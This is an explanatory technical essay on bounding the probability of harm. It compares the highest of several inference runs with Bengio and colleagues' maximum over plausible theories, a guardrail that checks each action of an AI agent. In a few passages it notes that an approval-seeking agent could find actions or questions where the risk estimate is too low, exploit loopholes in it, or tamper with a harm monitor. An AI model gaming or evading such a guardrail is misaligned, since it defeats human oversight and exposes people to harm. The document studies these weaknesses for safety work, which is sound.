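This is Wilks' formula. With γ = 0.95, 58 runs give a confidence β of 94.9% and 59 give 95.2%, so 59 is the smallest number that reaches 95%. The same arithmetic gave 59 chains for finding a mode whose basin contains 5% of the starting points. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 299 runs. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought the formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s.

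Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, point out that engineers sometimes misinterpret the formula by treating the highest of 59 runs as an upper limit on the output. A second set of 59 runs will have a higher maximum than the first half the time. Pál and Makai simulated 1,000 sets of 59 runs from a skewed distribution whose 95th percentile is about 27.7. The maximum was above this percentile in 940 sets, close to the number the formula predicts, but the maxima ranged from 22 to 132.

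The bound also doesn't rule out rare violations. Pál and Makai propose testing a method on a device that breaks its safety limit in 1% of its possible states. The formula gives a 55% chance that 59 random runs all miss those states. Pál and Makai recommend counting how many runs stay within the limit instead of looking at the maximum. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of states are safe, their table requires 99 of 100 runs to stay within the limit.

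The maximum can also be an unnecessarily high bound. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that for normally distributed outputs, the highest of 59 runs averages 2.31 standard deviations above the mean, while the true 95th percentile is at 1.645. They recommend using the fourth highest of 153 runs, which gives the same 95% confidence but averages 1.99. This is a better estimate of the percentile, but it excludes the three highest runs, one of which might be the only run to show a rare danger.

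Wilks' formula bounds a percentile of the distribution of run outputs. If the code always computes temperatures 200 degrees too low, the bound still holds for the outputs, but the real cladding may melt. Likewise, if an engineer starts 59 tank runs near the sound-weld theory and the highest estimate is 0.03, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such runs would give an estimate no higher than that, even though the exact harm probability is 0.20.

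The bound is more informative when each run draws one theory from the exact posterior. Each run's output is then a sample from the posterior distribution of the harm probability, so the highest of 59 outputs bounds the 95th percentile of that distribution. For the tank, this percentile is 0.62, the harm probability if the weld is cracked. The chance that all 59 draws miss the cracked-weld theory is 0.7⁵⁹, less than one in a billion. But this requires exact draws from the posterior, which approximate inference has trouble producing.

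### Faults that all the runs share

Reliability engineers face a similar problem with backup equipment. Three pumps are much safer than one if they break down for unrelated reasons, but a flood can stop all three. A common-cause model separates these two kinds of failure.

Applied to the maximum rule, the model says that with probability *c* a shared fault makes every run underestimate the harm. Otherwise, each run underestimates it independently with probability *q*. The highest estimate is then too low with probability

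c + (1 − c) qᴹ

| Number of runs | No shared fault (q = 0.2, c = 0) | Shared fault 5% of the time (q = 0.2, c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

With five runs, a 5% chance of a shared fault makes the rule fail about 160 times as often as it would if the runs were independent. The first few runs are still worthwhile, since going from one run to three reduces the failure rate from 24% to 5.8%. Further runs achieve almost nothing, because the failure rate cannot fall below the 5% chance of a shared fault.

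Tests on problems with known answers can bound c, which the spread does not reveal. If at least one run avoids underestimating on each of 299 independent test problems, a user can be 95% confident that all the runs underestimate together on less than 1% of problems of that kind. This is Wilks' arithmetic again, and it quickly becomes impractical for smaller risks. Showing with the same confidence that joint failures happen less than once in a billion cases would take about three billion tests. Butler and Finelli argue similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

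### Programs written independently

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

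The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. Two inputs caused eight programs to fail.

The results for individual programs show how little running a second or third program can add. Program 25 failed on 97 inputs. Program 3, written by a student at the other university, also failed on 94 of those 97, although chance would predict about 0.2 shared failures. Program 8 failed on 94 of the 97 too, so all three failed together on at least 91 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of triple failures in a million tests would have been less than 0.0001.

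Some of these shared faults came from natural misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there.

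The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its numbers do not transfer directly to inference. It also counted any wrong output as a failure, while the maximum rule fails only if all the errors are in the same direction. Still, it is strong evidence that separate work does not guarantee independent errors, and restarts of one inference program have much more in common than the students' programs did.

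Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was using the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

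Redundancy still helped, since a single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 131. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, but the other two members of a trio could usually outvote it. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs. A vote therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but much less well against a mistake that many programs share. The maximum rule has the same strengths and weaknesses, except that it needs only one correct warning, while a vote of three needs two.

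### When every run reports zero

Rare harms make the highest estimate too low even if the runs are independent and the sampler works perfectly. Suppose theories holding one ten-thousandth of the posterior make harm certain, and all others make it impossible. The exact harm probability is 0.0001. Four chains each produce 1,000 effective draws, and each reports the share of its draws that fall in the harmful region. The chance that none of the 4,000 draws does so is

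(1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

The highest of the four chains' estimates is never close to the exact answer of 1/10,000. If none of the draws is harmful, it is zero, and if even one is, it is at least 1/1,000, which is ten times too high.

A user can do better by pooling the draws. If 4,000 independent draws contain no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the harm probability is about 3/4,000, or 0.00075. This limit is 7.5 times the exact probability, but it is much more useful than a report of zero. It relies on the chains being able to reach the harmful region. If that region is a separate mode that no chain can enter, even a million harmless draws provide no such limit.

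### Estimates that are usually too low

Importance sampling is a common way to estimate the probability of rare events. It draws samples from a distribution, called the proposal, chosen to produce the event more often, then weights them with the same kind of weights that can correct a variational fit. With a good proposal, this works extremely well. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as small as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³ for a simple random process, using 100,000 simulated paths.

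With a poor proposal, most runs underestimate the probability of harm, even though the method is correct on average. Suppose the exact probability is 0.01. Every draw adds 0.001 to a run's total, and one draw in 1,000 adds a further 9 because it comes from a dangerous region that the proposal rarely samples. A run's estimate is its total divided by the number of draws. The average contribution per draw is 0.001 + 9/1,000 = 0.01, which equals the exact probability.

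Suppose the harm is 9 in a dangerous region with posterior probability 0.001, and 0.001 everywhere else, so the expected harm is about 0.01. A run of 100 independent posterior draws has a 90% chance of missing the dangerous region, which gives an estimate of 0.001. A single draw from that region raises the estimate to 0.091. All five of five such runs miss the region with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%, and otherwise the highest estimate is at least nine times too high. Pooling all 500 draws would underestimate the harm equally often, but with one draw from the dangerous region the estimate would be 0.019 instead of 0.091. Taking the maximum here therefore doesn't make underestimates less likely, and it makes overestimates worse.

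Li and colleagues warn that a poor proposal can do worse than sampling without any correction, and can even give estimates with infinite variance. This problem may not be visible in the runs. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes samplers that produce many examples of the event, all with moderate weights, so the estimated variance is small. The enormous weights that would change the answer are too improbable to show up.

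The number of draws needed depends on how far the proposal is from the posterior restricted to the harmful cases. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves closely matching upper and lower bounds, which put this number at roughly e to the power of the KL divergence between the two distributions, with the average taken over the restricted posterior. A divergence of 10 requires about 22,000 draws. A user who doesn't know where the harmful cases are can't calculate the number beforehand.

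Runs that find one route to harm may still underestimate the probability of harm. The methods of Li and colleagues centre the proposal on the most probable route to the event, and their guarantees assume that this route dominates. This is hard to verify in problems with many dimensions. If a second route matters and the proposal rarely covers it, all the runs can miss it and agree on an estimate that is too low.

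Overshooting, on the other hand, has a general limit. If an estimate is never negative and its average equals the exact answer, it can be *k* or more times the exact answer with probability at most 1/k, since otherwise its average would be too high. This is Markov's inequality. For the highest of M such estimates, the probability is at most

M/k

The highest of five runs' harm estimates is 100 or more times too high at most 5% of the time, even if the runs are dependent.

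No similar limit exists for underestimates. An estimate that is zero 99.9% of the time and 1,000 times the exact answer otherwise is correct on average, but five independent runs all return zero 99.5% of the time. Markov's inequality also requires estimates that are correct on average, so it does not apply to chains stuck in one mode.

### An agent that searches for approval

The maximum rule is weaker when an agent chooses among many actions. With five independent runs and q = 0.2, the highest estimate for a given dangerous action is too low only 0.03% of the time. But if the agent checks 10,000 dangerous actions, their errors are unrelated, and every underestimate is low enough for approval, then about three will pass on average, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. As with the reward models, searching for the best score will tend to lead the agent to one of these.

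Offline reinforcement learning is a good place to study this problem. An agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. Neural networks estimate each action's value, the total future reward it should lead to. Some of these estimates are far too high for actions that are rare in the data. The agent chooses actions with high estimated values, so it favors these overestimated actions, and it never finds out that they are bad because it cannot try them.

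A common remedy is to train *N* value networks and use the lowest estimate, as the engineer uses the highest harm estimate and some reward-model ensembles use the lowest score. An and colleagues tested a version that also uses the lowest estimate in training, where each network learns to predict the immediate reward plus the lowest estimate of the value of what follows.

On some tasks, performance depended heavily on the number of networks. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On recordings of a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the basic method with two networks scored 0.8, while a version with 500 scored 100.3. The Hopper tasks that needed large ensembles required 200 to 500 networks.

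### Why similar networks needed such large ensembles

An and colleagues traced the problem to networks that were too similar. The networks agreed on the recorded actions, and their estimates also changed in almost the same way in some directions away from those actions. The estimates stayed close together there, so taking the lowest one barely reduced the value of an unfamiliar action.

Suppose an unfamiliar action looks 0.3 better than a recorded one only because of a shared error, and the networks' estimates for it have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, a penalty of 0.15, so the agent still prefers the unfamiliar action. Raising the penalty to 0.3 takes about 500 networks, since the lowest of 500 is on average 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation were 0.2, ten networks would be enough.

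An and colleagues added a training term that penalises networks whose estimates change in similar ways as the action changes. The Hopper tasks then needed fewer than 50 networks. Over 18 robot tasks, the average score was 85.2, compared with 84.5 for the larger ensembles without this term and 73.7 for the previous best method. Memory use on the largest task fell from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes. On a robot-hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps, the score rose from 9.5 to 52.1.

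These results show that more varied networks can make the lowest estimate a better guide for an agent, but not that the spread matches the posterior uncertainty, because the user chooses the size of the diversity term. In the example, doubling the standard deviation worked because the shared error happened to be 0.3. With a shared error of 3, the agent would still have preferred the wrong action.

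Whether a pessimistic estimate is actually cautious also depends on how the networks are trained. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, examined the common practice of training every network towards the same pessimistic target. They used the mean of the estimates minus their standard deviation, which is closely related to the lowest estimate. In 221 of 1,000 simulated problems, the shared target turned the intended penalty into a bonus, making the estimate too optimistic. They proved that this cannot happen in their setting when each network learns from its own target. Ensembles that imitate separate networks but use less computation did not match fully separate ones on the harder tasks.

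### How much caution is useful

No single amount of caution works for every task. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) subtracts a fixed multiple of the networks' standard deviation from their mean estimate. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the scores were 77.4 on recordings of a two-legged robot and 13.7 on a set of Hopper recordings. With no penalty, they were 82.5 and 58.1. Taking the lowest of four normally distributed estimates gives about the same penalty, on average, as subtracting one standard deviation. Each setting was trained only once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the drop from 58.1 to 13.7 is large enough to take seriously. Changing N has the same drawback, because it multiplies the penalty by the same factor everywhere.

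Taking the lowest estimate for each action can also give a lower value than any individual network does. Suppose one network estimates the values of actions A and B as 0 and 10, and another estimates them as 10 and 0. Under either network, choosing between A and B with a coin toss is worth 5. But the lowest estimate is 0 for both actions, so the coin toss appears to be worth 0.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by considering the values of all actions together. Their best-performing ensemble version also takes the worst case only from a region that covers 90% of the networks' estimates, excluding the most extreme ones. On a simulated Moon-landing task with 1,000 recorded steps, it scored 97, compared with 69 for the lowest-estimate rule. With 100,000 steps, the scores were closer, at 104 and 98.

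Leaving out extreme estimates makes sense when the goal is a high average reward, which these scores measure. It is riskier when one mistake could be catastrophic. If four tank runs miss the crack and a fifth finds it, leaving out the outlier discards the only run that would make the engineer refuse.

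## How the maximum over runs differs from the maximum over plausible theories

A cautious engineer can take the highest harm probability over theories instead of over runs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) develops this idea for a guardrail that checks each action before an AI agent takes it. The two rules measure different things, and one can give 0.027 where the other gives 0.9.

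### The committee argument

Suppose the experts on a committee have theories that all fit the data equally well, and one expert's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Averaging their harm probabilities weights them equally, so the average can be far too low if the correct expert is in the minority. The highest harm probability can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct expert's.

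The two theories about the tank form a committee. Their posterior average harm probability is 0.20, but Bengio and colleagues want to bound the harm probability under the true theory. That probability is either 0.02 or 0.62, so the bound must be at least 0.62 to hold under both theories.

Real theories are not equally plausible, and a large enough set of them will include one that predicts disaster from every action. The bounds therefore use each theory's posterior probability, or weight, to determine which theories to include.

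### A bound for independent data

One bound applies when observations are independent and identically distributed. The user multiplies each theory's weight by its harm probability and picks the theory with the largest product, called the cautious theory. For the tank, the products are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.186, so the cautious theory is the cracked weld and the bound is its harm probability, 0.62.

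Let the true theory have weight *w\** and harm probability *h\**, and let the cautious theory have *w* and *h*. If no theory has more weight than the true one, then

w\* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w\* × h\*

The left inequality holds because w\* is at least w, and the right one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*.

The true theory eventually gets the most weight if its prior weight was above zero and no other theory makes identical predictions. For example, if the weld is cracked, each further independent scan shifts the log-odds towards the crack by 0.58 on average. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed to make the bound safe, and with fewer the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has weight 0.1 and harm probability 0.8, while a false one has weight 0.9 and harm probability 0.1. The products are 0.08 and 0.09, so the user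 picks the false theory and gets a bound of 0.1.

If the true theory has no prior weight, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a user who considers only two theories, that heads has probability *p* or 1 − *p*. With *p* = 0.9, each head multiplies the odds between the theories by 9 and each tail divides them by 9. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one in favour of a false theory. With more tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, although exact inference runs would agree with each other throughout.

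### A bound for an agent's own data

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. A more general bound allows for this and relies on the true theory's weight being unlikely to fall very far.

To see why, suppose that the weld is cracked, and take the reciprocal of that weight. The prior weight of the crack is 0.5, so the reciprocal starts at 2. With probability 0.36, the scan is clean, which lowers the weight to 0.3 and raises the reciprocal to 3.33. With probability 0.64, the scan shows a fault, which raises the weight to 0.8 and lowers the reciprocal to 1.25. The average reciprocal after the scan is 0.36 × 3.33 + 0.64 × 1.25 = 2, the same as before.

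In general, new data never raise the average reciprocal of the true theory's weight. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to all times at once, the probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

The next step is to define which theories are plausible. Rank them from most to least probable. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

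α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the plausible set. The highest harm probability in the set is then never below the true one.

As long as the true theory is in the set, the bound over plausible theories is valid for every action at once, so trying more actions doesn't help an agent get around it. This is a major advantage over the maximum over runs, where an agent that tries thousands of dangerous actions will probably find one whose danger five runs all underestimate.

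The guarantee requires the correct posterior weights, though, and a lower limit on the true theory's prior weight. Nobody has identified the true theory, so in practice the user has to choose that limit, and the guarantee doesn't cover a true theory with less prior weight.

### Two maxima from one posterior

Suppose one theory has weight 0.97 and harm probability 0, and another has weight 0.03 and harm probability 0.9. The posterior average harm probability is 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027. Every exact run returns this value, so the maximum over any number of runs is also 0.027. If α is 0.0005, both theories are plausible and the maximum over theories is 0.9. With a limit of 0.05, an engineer would approve the action using the maximum over runs but refuse it using the maximum over plausible theories.

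Both numbers are correct. If the engineer approves 1,000 separate actions like this one and the posterior is well calibrated, about 27 will cause harm, so the average is the right number for weighing expected harm against benefits. But if the second theory is true, this action has a 90% chance of causing harm, and using the maximum over theories protects against that case.

Any extra caution from using the maximum over runs instead of the average comes from inference error, so it disappears as better computation brings the runs closer together. The gap between 0.027 and 0.9 comes from posterior uncertainty and remains until new data make one of the theories implausible.

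Ordinary data can never separate some theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when a monitoring system records harm. While the system works, both make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Suppose the theory about records has 90% of the weight and assigns a harm probability of 0 to tampering with the monitor, while the other theory assigns a probability of 1. The weighted average stays at 0.1 no matter how much of this data arrives, while the maximum over plausible theories is 1.

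A user can also take a maximum over priors. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) updates every prior that fits the analyst's limited knowledge and reports the worst result. Suppose the engineer knows only that between 40% and 70% of old tanks have cracked welds. After the clean scan, the posterior probability of a crack is between 22% and 50%, and the highest average harm probability is 0.32. For the tank, the maximum is 0.20 over exact runs, 0.32 over these priors and 0.62 over theories.

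### How many draws the bound needs

If each run returns one theory drawn from the posterior, the maximum over runs equals the maximum over theories only if at least one run draws the theory with the highest estimate. In the two-theory example, five such runs have an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of all missing the dangerous theory, in which case the highest estimate is 0. A 95% chance of drawing it at least once requires 99 runs.

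The bound usually needs far more. Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and the engineer allows a 5% chance of failure. Then α must be just below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Every plausible theory has at least this share of the set's total weight, so the set contains at most about 2,000 theories. By the same formula as for chains that must find a mode, a 95% chance of drawing a theory of weight 0.0005 requires

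n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9995 ≈ 5,990

independent, exact draws. If the draws include the true theory, their highest harm probability is a valid bound. But the true theory's weight may have fallen below 0.0005, or the draws may miss it, so the total chance of failure can be close to 10%.

| Prior weight of the true theory | Smallest weight that counts (5% failure) | Draws for a 95% chance of finding such a theory |
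|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 119 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5,990 |
| 1/1,024 | 0.00005 | about 61,000 |
| 1/2¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³² | about 8 × 10³¹ |

The last row is relevant to Scientist AI, a system proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Its prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, so a theory that takes 100 bits has a prior weight of about 1/2¹⁰⁰. No computer could find such a theory by random draws if its posterior weight were close to the lower limit.

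Approximate methods need even more computation. A Markov chain that needs 39 correlated draws for each independent one, as in an earlier example, takes about 234,000 steps to produce 5,990 independent draws, and it must also be able to reach the theory. A deep ensemble would need 5,990 networks even if each were an exact draw from the posterior.

### Searching for a cautious theory

A program can search for a dangerous theory instead of waiting for random draws to produce one. Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling theories at a low temperature. At temperature *T*, a sampler picks each theory with probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/*T*.

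A theory's score is its weight times its harm probability. For the tank, the scores are 0.014 and 0.186, so the sampler picks the cracked weld 93% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 99.4% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, it almost always picks the theory with the highest score. An annealed search starts at a high temperature, so it can move between distant theories, then gradually lowers the temperature.

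The score must include the harm probability, because lowering the temperature of the posterior alone makes improbable theories even harder to find. In the two-theory example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the dangerous theory's share of the draws from 3% to 0.1%.

The theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability isn't always the plausible theory with the highest harm probability. To find the latter, the search must maximise harm probability and compare each candidate's weight with the combined weight of all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. If the search misses some of the higher-ranked theories, the error is at least a cautious one, because their combined weight comes out too low and a dangerous candidate passes the comparison more easily.

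Taking the maximum over runs makes sense for this kind of search. If the weight comparison is exact, every theory that a search accepts has a harm probability no higher than the maximum over all plausible theories. The highest result so far is therefore the closest to that maximum, and more searches can't overshoot it. When runs instead estimate the posterior average, adding runs raises the highest result through random error alone.

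One plausible theory that predicts harm is enough to refuse an action, but failing to find one is weaker grounds for approving it, because every search may have started in the wrong basin.

A thorough search can also make the guardrail too cautious. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues leave this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

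### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both bounds on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown rewards. Each of the ten actions had ten features, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of counted features that were 1 for that action. Each reward was this average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

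The agent was given the features but not the hidden list. It started with equal prior weight on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, updated the weights after every reward, and tended to choose actions with high expected rewards. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, but if a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Seeking high rewards therefore conflicted with safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might.

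A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit, and the episode ended if it blocked every action. The experiment compared guardrails based on the two bounds with one that used the posterior average and one that used the true theory. Each ran for 10,000 episodes at each setting.

With a strict limit, the guardrail given the truth had almost no explosions. With a limit of 0.1, it had many, because small risks add up over many actions. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The guardrail based on the posterior average had no explosions with strict limits and many with looser ones, and it generally earned less than the one given the truth.

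The plausible-set guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the set contained few theories, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but reward was low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the bound for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α, although the data here were not independent.

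The theorem's guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. In a separate test without guardrails, when α was large, the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But this was mostly due to the safer actions. For actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large.

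The experiment fairly tests the rules under perfect inference. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the settings as toy ones that allow exact Bayesian calculations. A computer can check all 1,024 theories directly, which is far less work than the 61,000 draws in the table. The results therefore don't show how the guardrails perform when the posterior weights are wrong.

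### When the weights are only estimates

Errors in the estimated posterior can remove the dangerous theory from the plausible set. If every run on the tank starts near the sound-weld theory and never reaches the crack theory, the set contains one theory and the bound is 0.02. The same happens if the system keeps only the most probable theory, which Bengio and colleagues mention as the simplest way to approximate a posterior.

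Lowering α can correct for moderate errors in the estimated weights. If the estimated weights add up to one and none is more than ten times too low, dividing α by ten restores the guarantee, but it makes the guardrail more cautious and requires about ten times as many draws. A theory whose estimated weight is zero stays excluded at any positive α.

Bengio and colleagues list approximation error among their open problems. They ask how to correct conservatively for a neural network's mistakes, and how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

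The 2025 Scientist AI proposal distinguishes between a network missing a whole mode and finding the mode but getting its shape slightly wrong. For errors in shape, Bengio and colleagues propose putting a confidence interval around the harm probability and using a stricter limit when the interval is wide. They call this uncertainty computational, because more computation can reduce it without new data. For missed modes, they suggest giving the system every existing human theory to evaluate, but acknowledge that it still isn't guaranteed to find all the good ones.

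The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior average, not a maximum over theories. Even with perfect inference, it would use 0.027 in the two-theory example. The paper's safety claims are therefore relative to the posterior, which may underestimate a danger if the data contain too little information about it.

Suppose this guardrail's limit on the increase in log-odds is 1, and the harm probability is 0.01 if the system stays silent and 0.027 if it answers. The increase is 1.01, so the system should stay silent. If the predictor underestimates the second probability as 0.02, the increase appears to be only 0.70 and the system answers. A limit of 0.6 would have prevented this mistake.

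Bengio and colleagues therefore say that users should set the limit conservatively to allow for estimation error. In their example, if an estimate is within 0.01 of the exact posterior value with 99% probability, a user who wants that value to be below 0.05 should accept only estimates below 0.04. They also recommend withholding answers when the approximation error is large.

The size of the error is hard to know. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring computational uncertainty to future work, along with a separate estimator of the error that would let the limit adapt. Their accuracy argument assumes that large errors become rare among the questions the system receives in use. They concede that after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some questions. An agent that searches for approval could find those questions.

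Basing the missing margin on the spread between runs would not have helped with the four tank runs that gave 0.02 or 0.03. A margin of three standard deviations would lower the engineer's limit only from 0.05 to 0.035, and all four values would still pass.

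## Making runs differ and testing for the errors they share

Agreement is better evidence when the runs have less in common. A user can vary the starting points, the sampler, the pretraining or the training objective, but each change removes only the errors that come from the part that varies. Tests on problems with known answers and tests that use the posterior density can reveal some of the remaining errors.

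### Starts from the prior

Drawing each run's starting point from the prior removes errors that come from starting every run near one theory. Half of all old tanks have cracked welds, so at least one of four runs would start at the crack theory 94% of the time. The four tank runs that returned 0.02 or 0.03 would then probably have disagreed.

Starting chains from independent draws from the prior works less well when the data have changed the odds a lot. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 1%, but the data are 99 times as probable under it as under its rivals. Its posterior probability is 50%, yet four chains that stay where they start will all miss it 96% of the time. Changing where the chains start also doesn't remove errors in the sampler or the model.

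### Tempering

Tempering raises the posterior density to the power 1/*T*. When the temperature *T* is above 1, this flattens the density and helps chains cross between modes. In the two-mode experiment by Matsui Smola, the density drops by a factor of 40 trillion between the modes. A temperature of 16 would reduce that factor to its sixteenth root, about 7, and a chain can easily cross a drop of that size.

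Parallel tempering runs chains at several temperatures and regularly proposes that two of them swap states. If a chain at temperature T₁ is at *x* and a hotter one at T₂ is at *y*, they swap with probability

(p(y)/p(x)) to the power (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

or with certainty if this is above 1. The coldest chain, at T = 1, can therefore take over a state that a hotter chain found in another mode, and the rule keeps its long-run distribution equal to the posterior.

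Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti (2019), in *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings*, compared 12 tempered chains with an ordinary Gibbs sampler on an Ising model with 1,024 sites by estimating an upper bound on each sampler's distance from the target distribution. The bound fell much sooner for tempering than for the Gibbs sampler, where it stayed on a plateau for a long time. Each tempered step updates 12 chains, so comparing the samplers by number of steps overstates tempering's advantage.

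Tempering removes some of the barriers between modes, but it can leave the weights of the modes wrong. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, studied annealed importance sampling, in which each run starts with a draw from the prior, then samples from the prior times the likelihood to the power β as β rises in stages from 0 to 1. One of their targets had four modes with a deep barrier between them, and the largest mode held 87% of the probability.

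The runs could cross the barrier only while β was low. If crossings stop at β = 0.3, for example, when the largest mode holds about 45% of the probability, roughly 45% of the runs stay in that mode even as its correct share rises to 87%. After 100 stages, the runs in the experiment were still split between the modes in the wrong proportions. More runs would repeat this error, but weighting each run by its importance ratio corrects it on average.

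### Different algorithms on the same model

A second algorithm can reveal an error that every run of the first one makes. Biswas and colleagues compared two versions of the Langevin sampler, which moves up the slope of the log posterior and adds random noise. The unadjusted version accepts every move and converges to a slightly wrong distribution. The adjusted version adds a Metropolis accept-or-reject step, which removes this error.

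For a posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, an unadjusted step with size ε is

new x = (1 − ε)x + √(2ε) × noise

When the chain has settled, its variance *v* satisfies v = (1 − ε)²v + 2ε, so v = 1/(1 − ε/2). With ε = 0.5, the variance is 1.33 instead of 1. If harm occurs when x exceeds 2, every unadjusted chain gives a harm probability of about 0.042 instead of 0.023, wherever it starts. R-hat between these chains would be near 1, but comparing them with one long adjusted chain would reveal the error.

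Two algorithms often use the same code for the likelihood, so they share its bugs. Separate implementations help expose these bugs. Grosse and colleagues found a bug in WebPPL while comparing ways of writing one model in Stan and WebPPL. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share mistakes, and even two correct programs share any errors in the model.

With neural networks, users can also vary the pretraining, which helped with reward models but left some errors that all the members shared.

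### Pushing ensemble members apart

In a repulsive ensemble, the networks train together, and each step moves every network towards a better fit and away from the others. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) shows that, for some kinds of repulsion, the distribution of the networks converges to the posterior as their number grows without limit. Each update follows the gradient of the log posterior minus the gradient of the log density of the networks. Where the networks are more crowded than they would be under the posterior, the repulsion is stronger than the pull towards a better fit, and some of them move out. The two forces cancel when the networks are distributed like the posterior.

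The repulsion can act on the networks' weights or on their predictions. Two networks with different weights can make the same predictions, so pushing the weights apart may not make the predictions differ. On a small regression problem with a gap in the data, ordinary ensembles and ensembles with repulsion between weights were too certain inside the gap. Repulsion between predictions gave results close to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

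The results on images were mixed. In the table, detection is the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher predictive entropy than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The repulsion figures are for the simplest of the three versions that D'Angelo and Fortuin tested.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, clothing images | Detection, clothing images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Detection, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
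| Ordinary | 91.1% | 0.958 | 85.6% | 0.843 |
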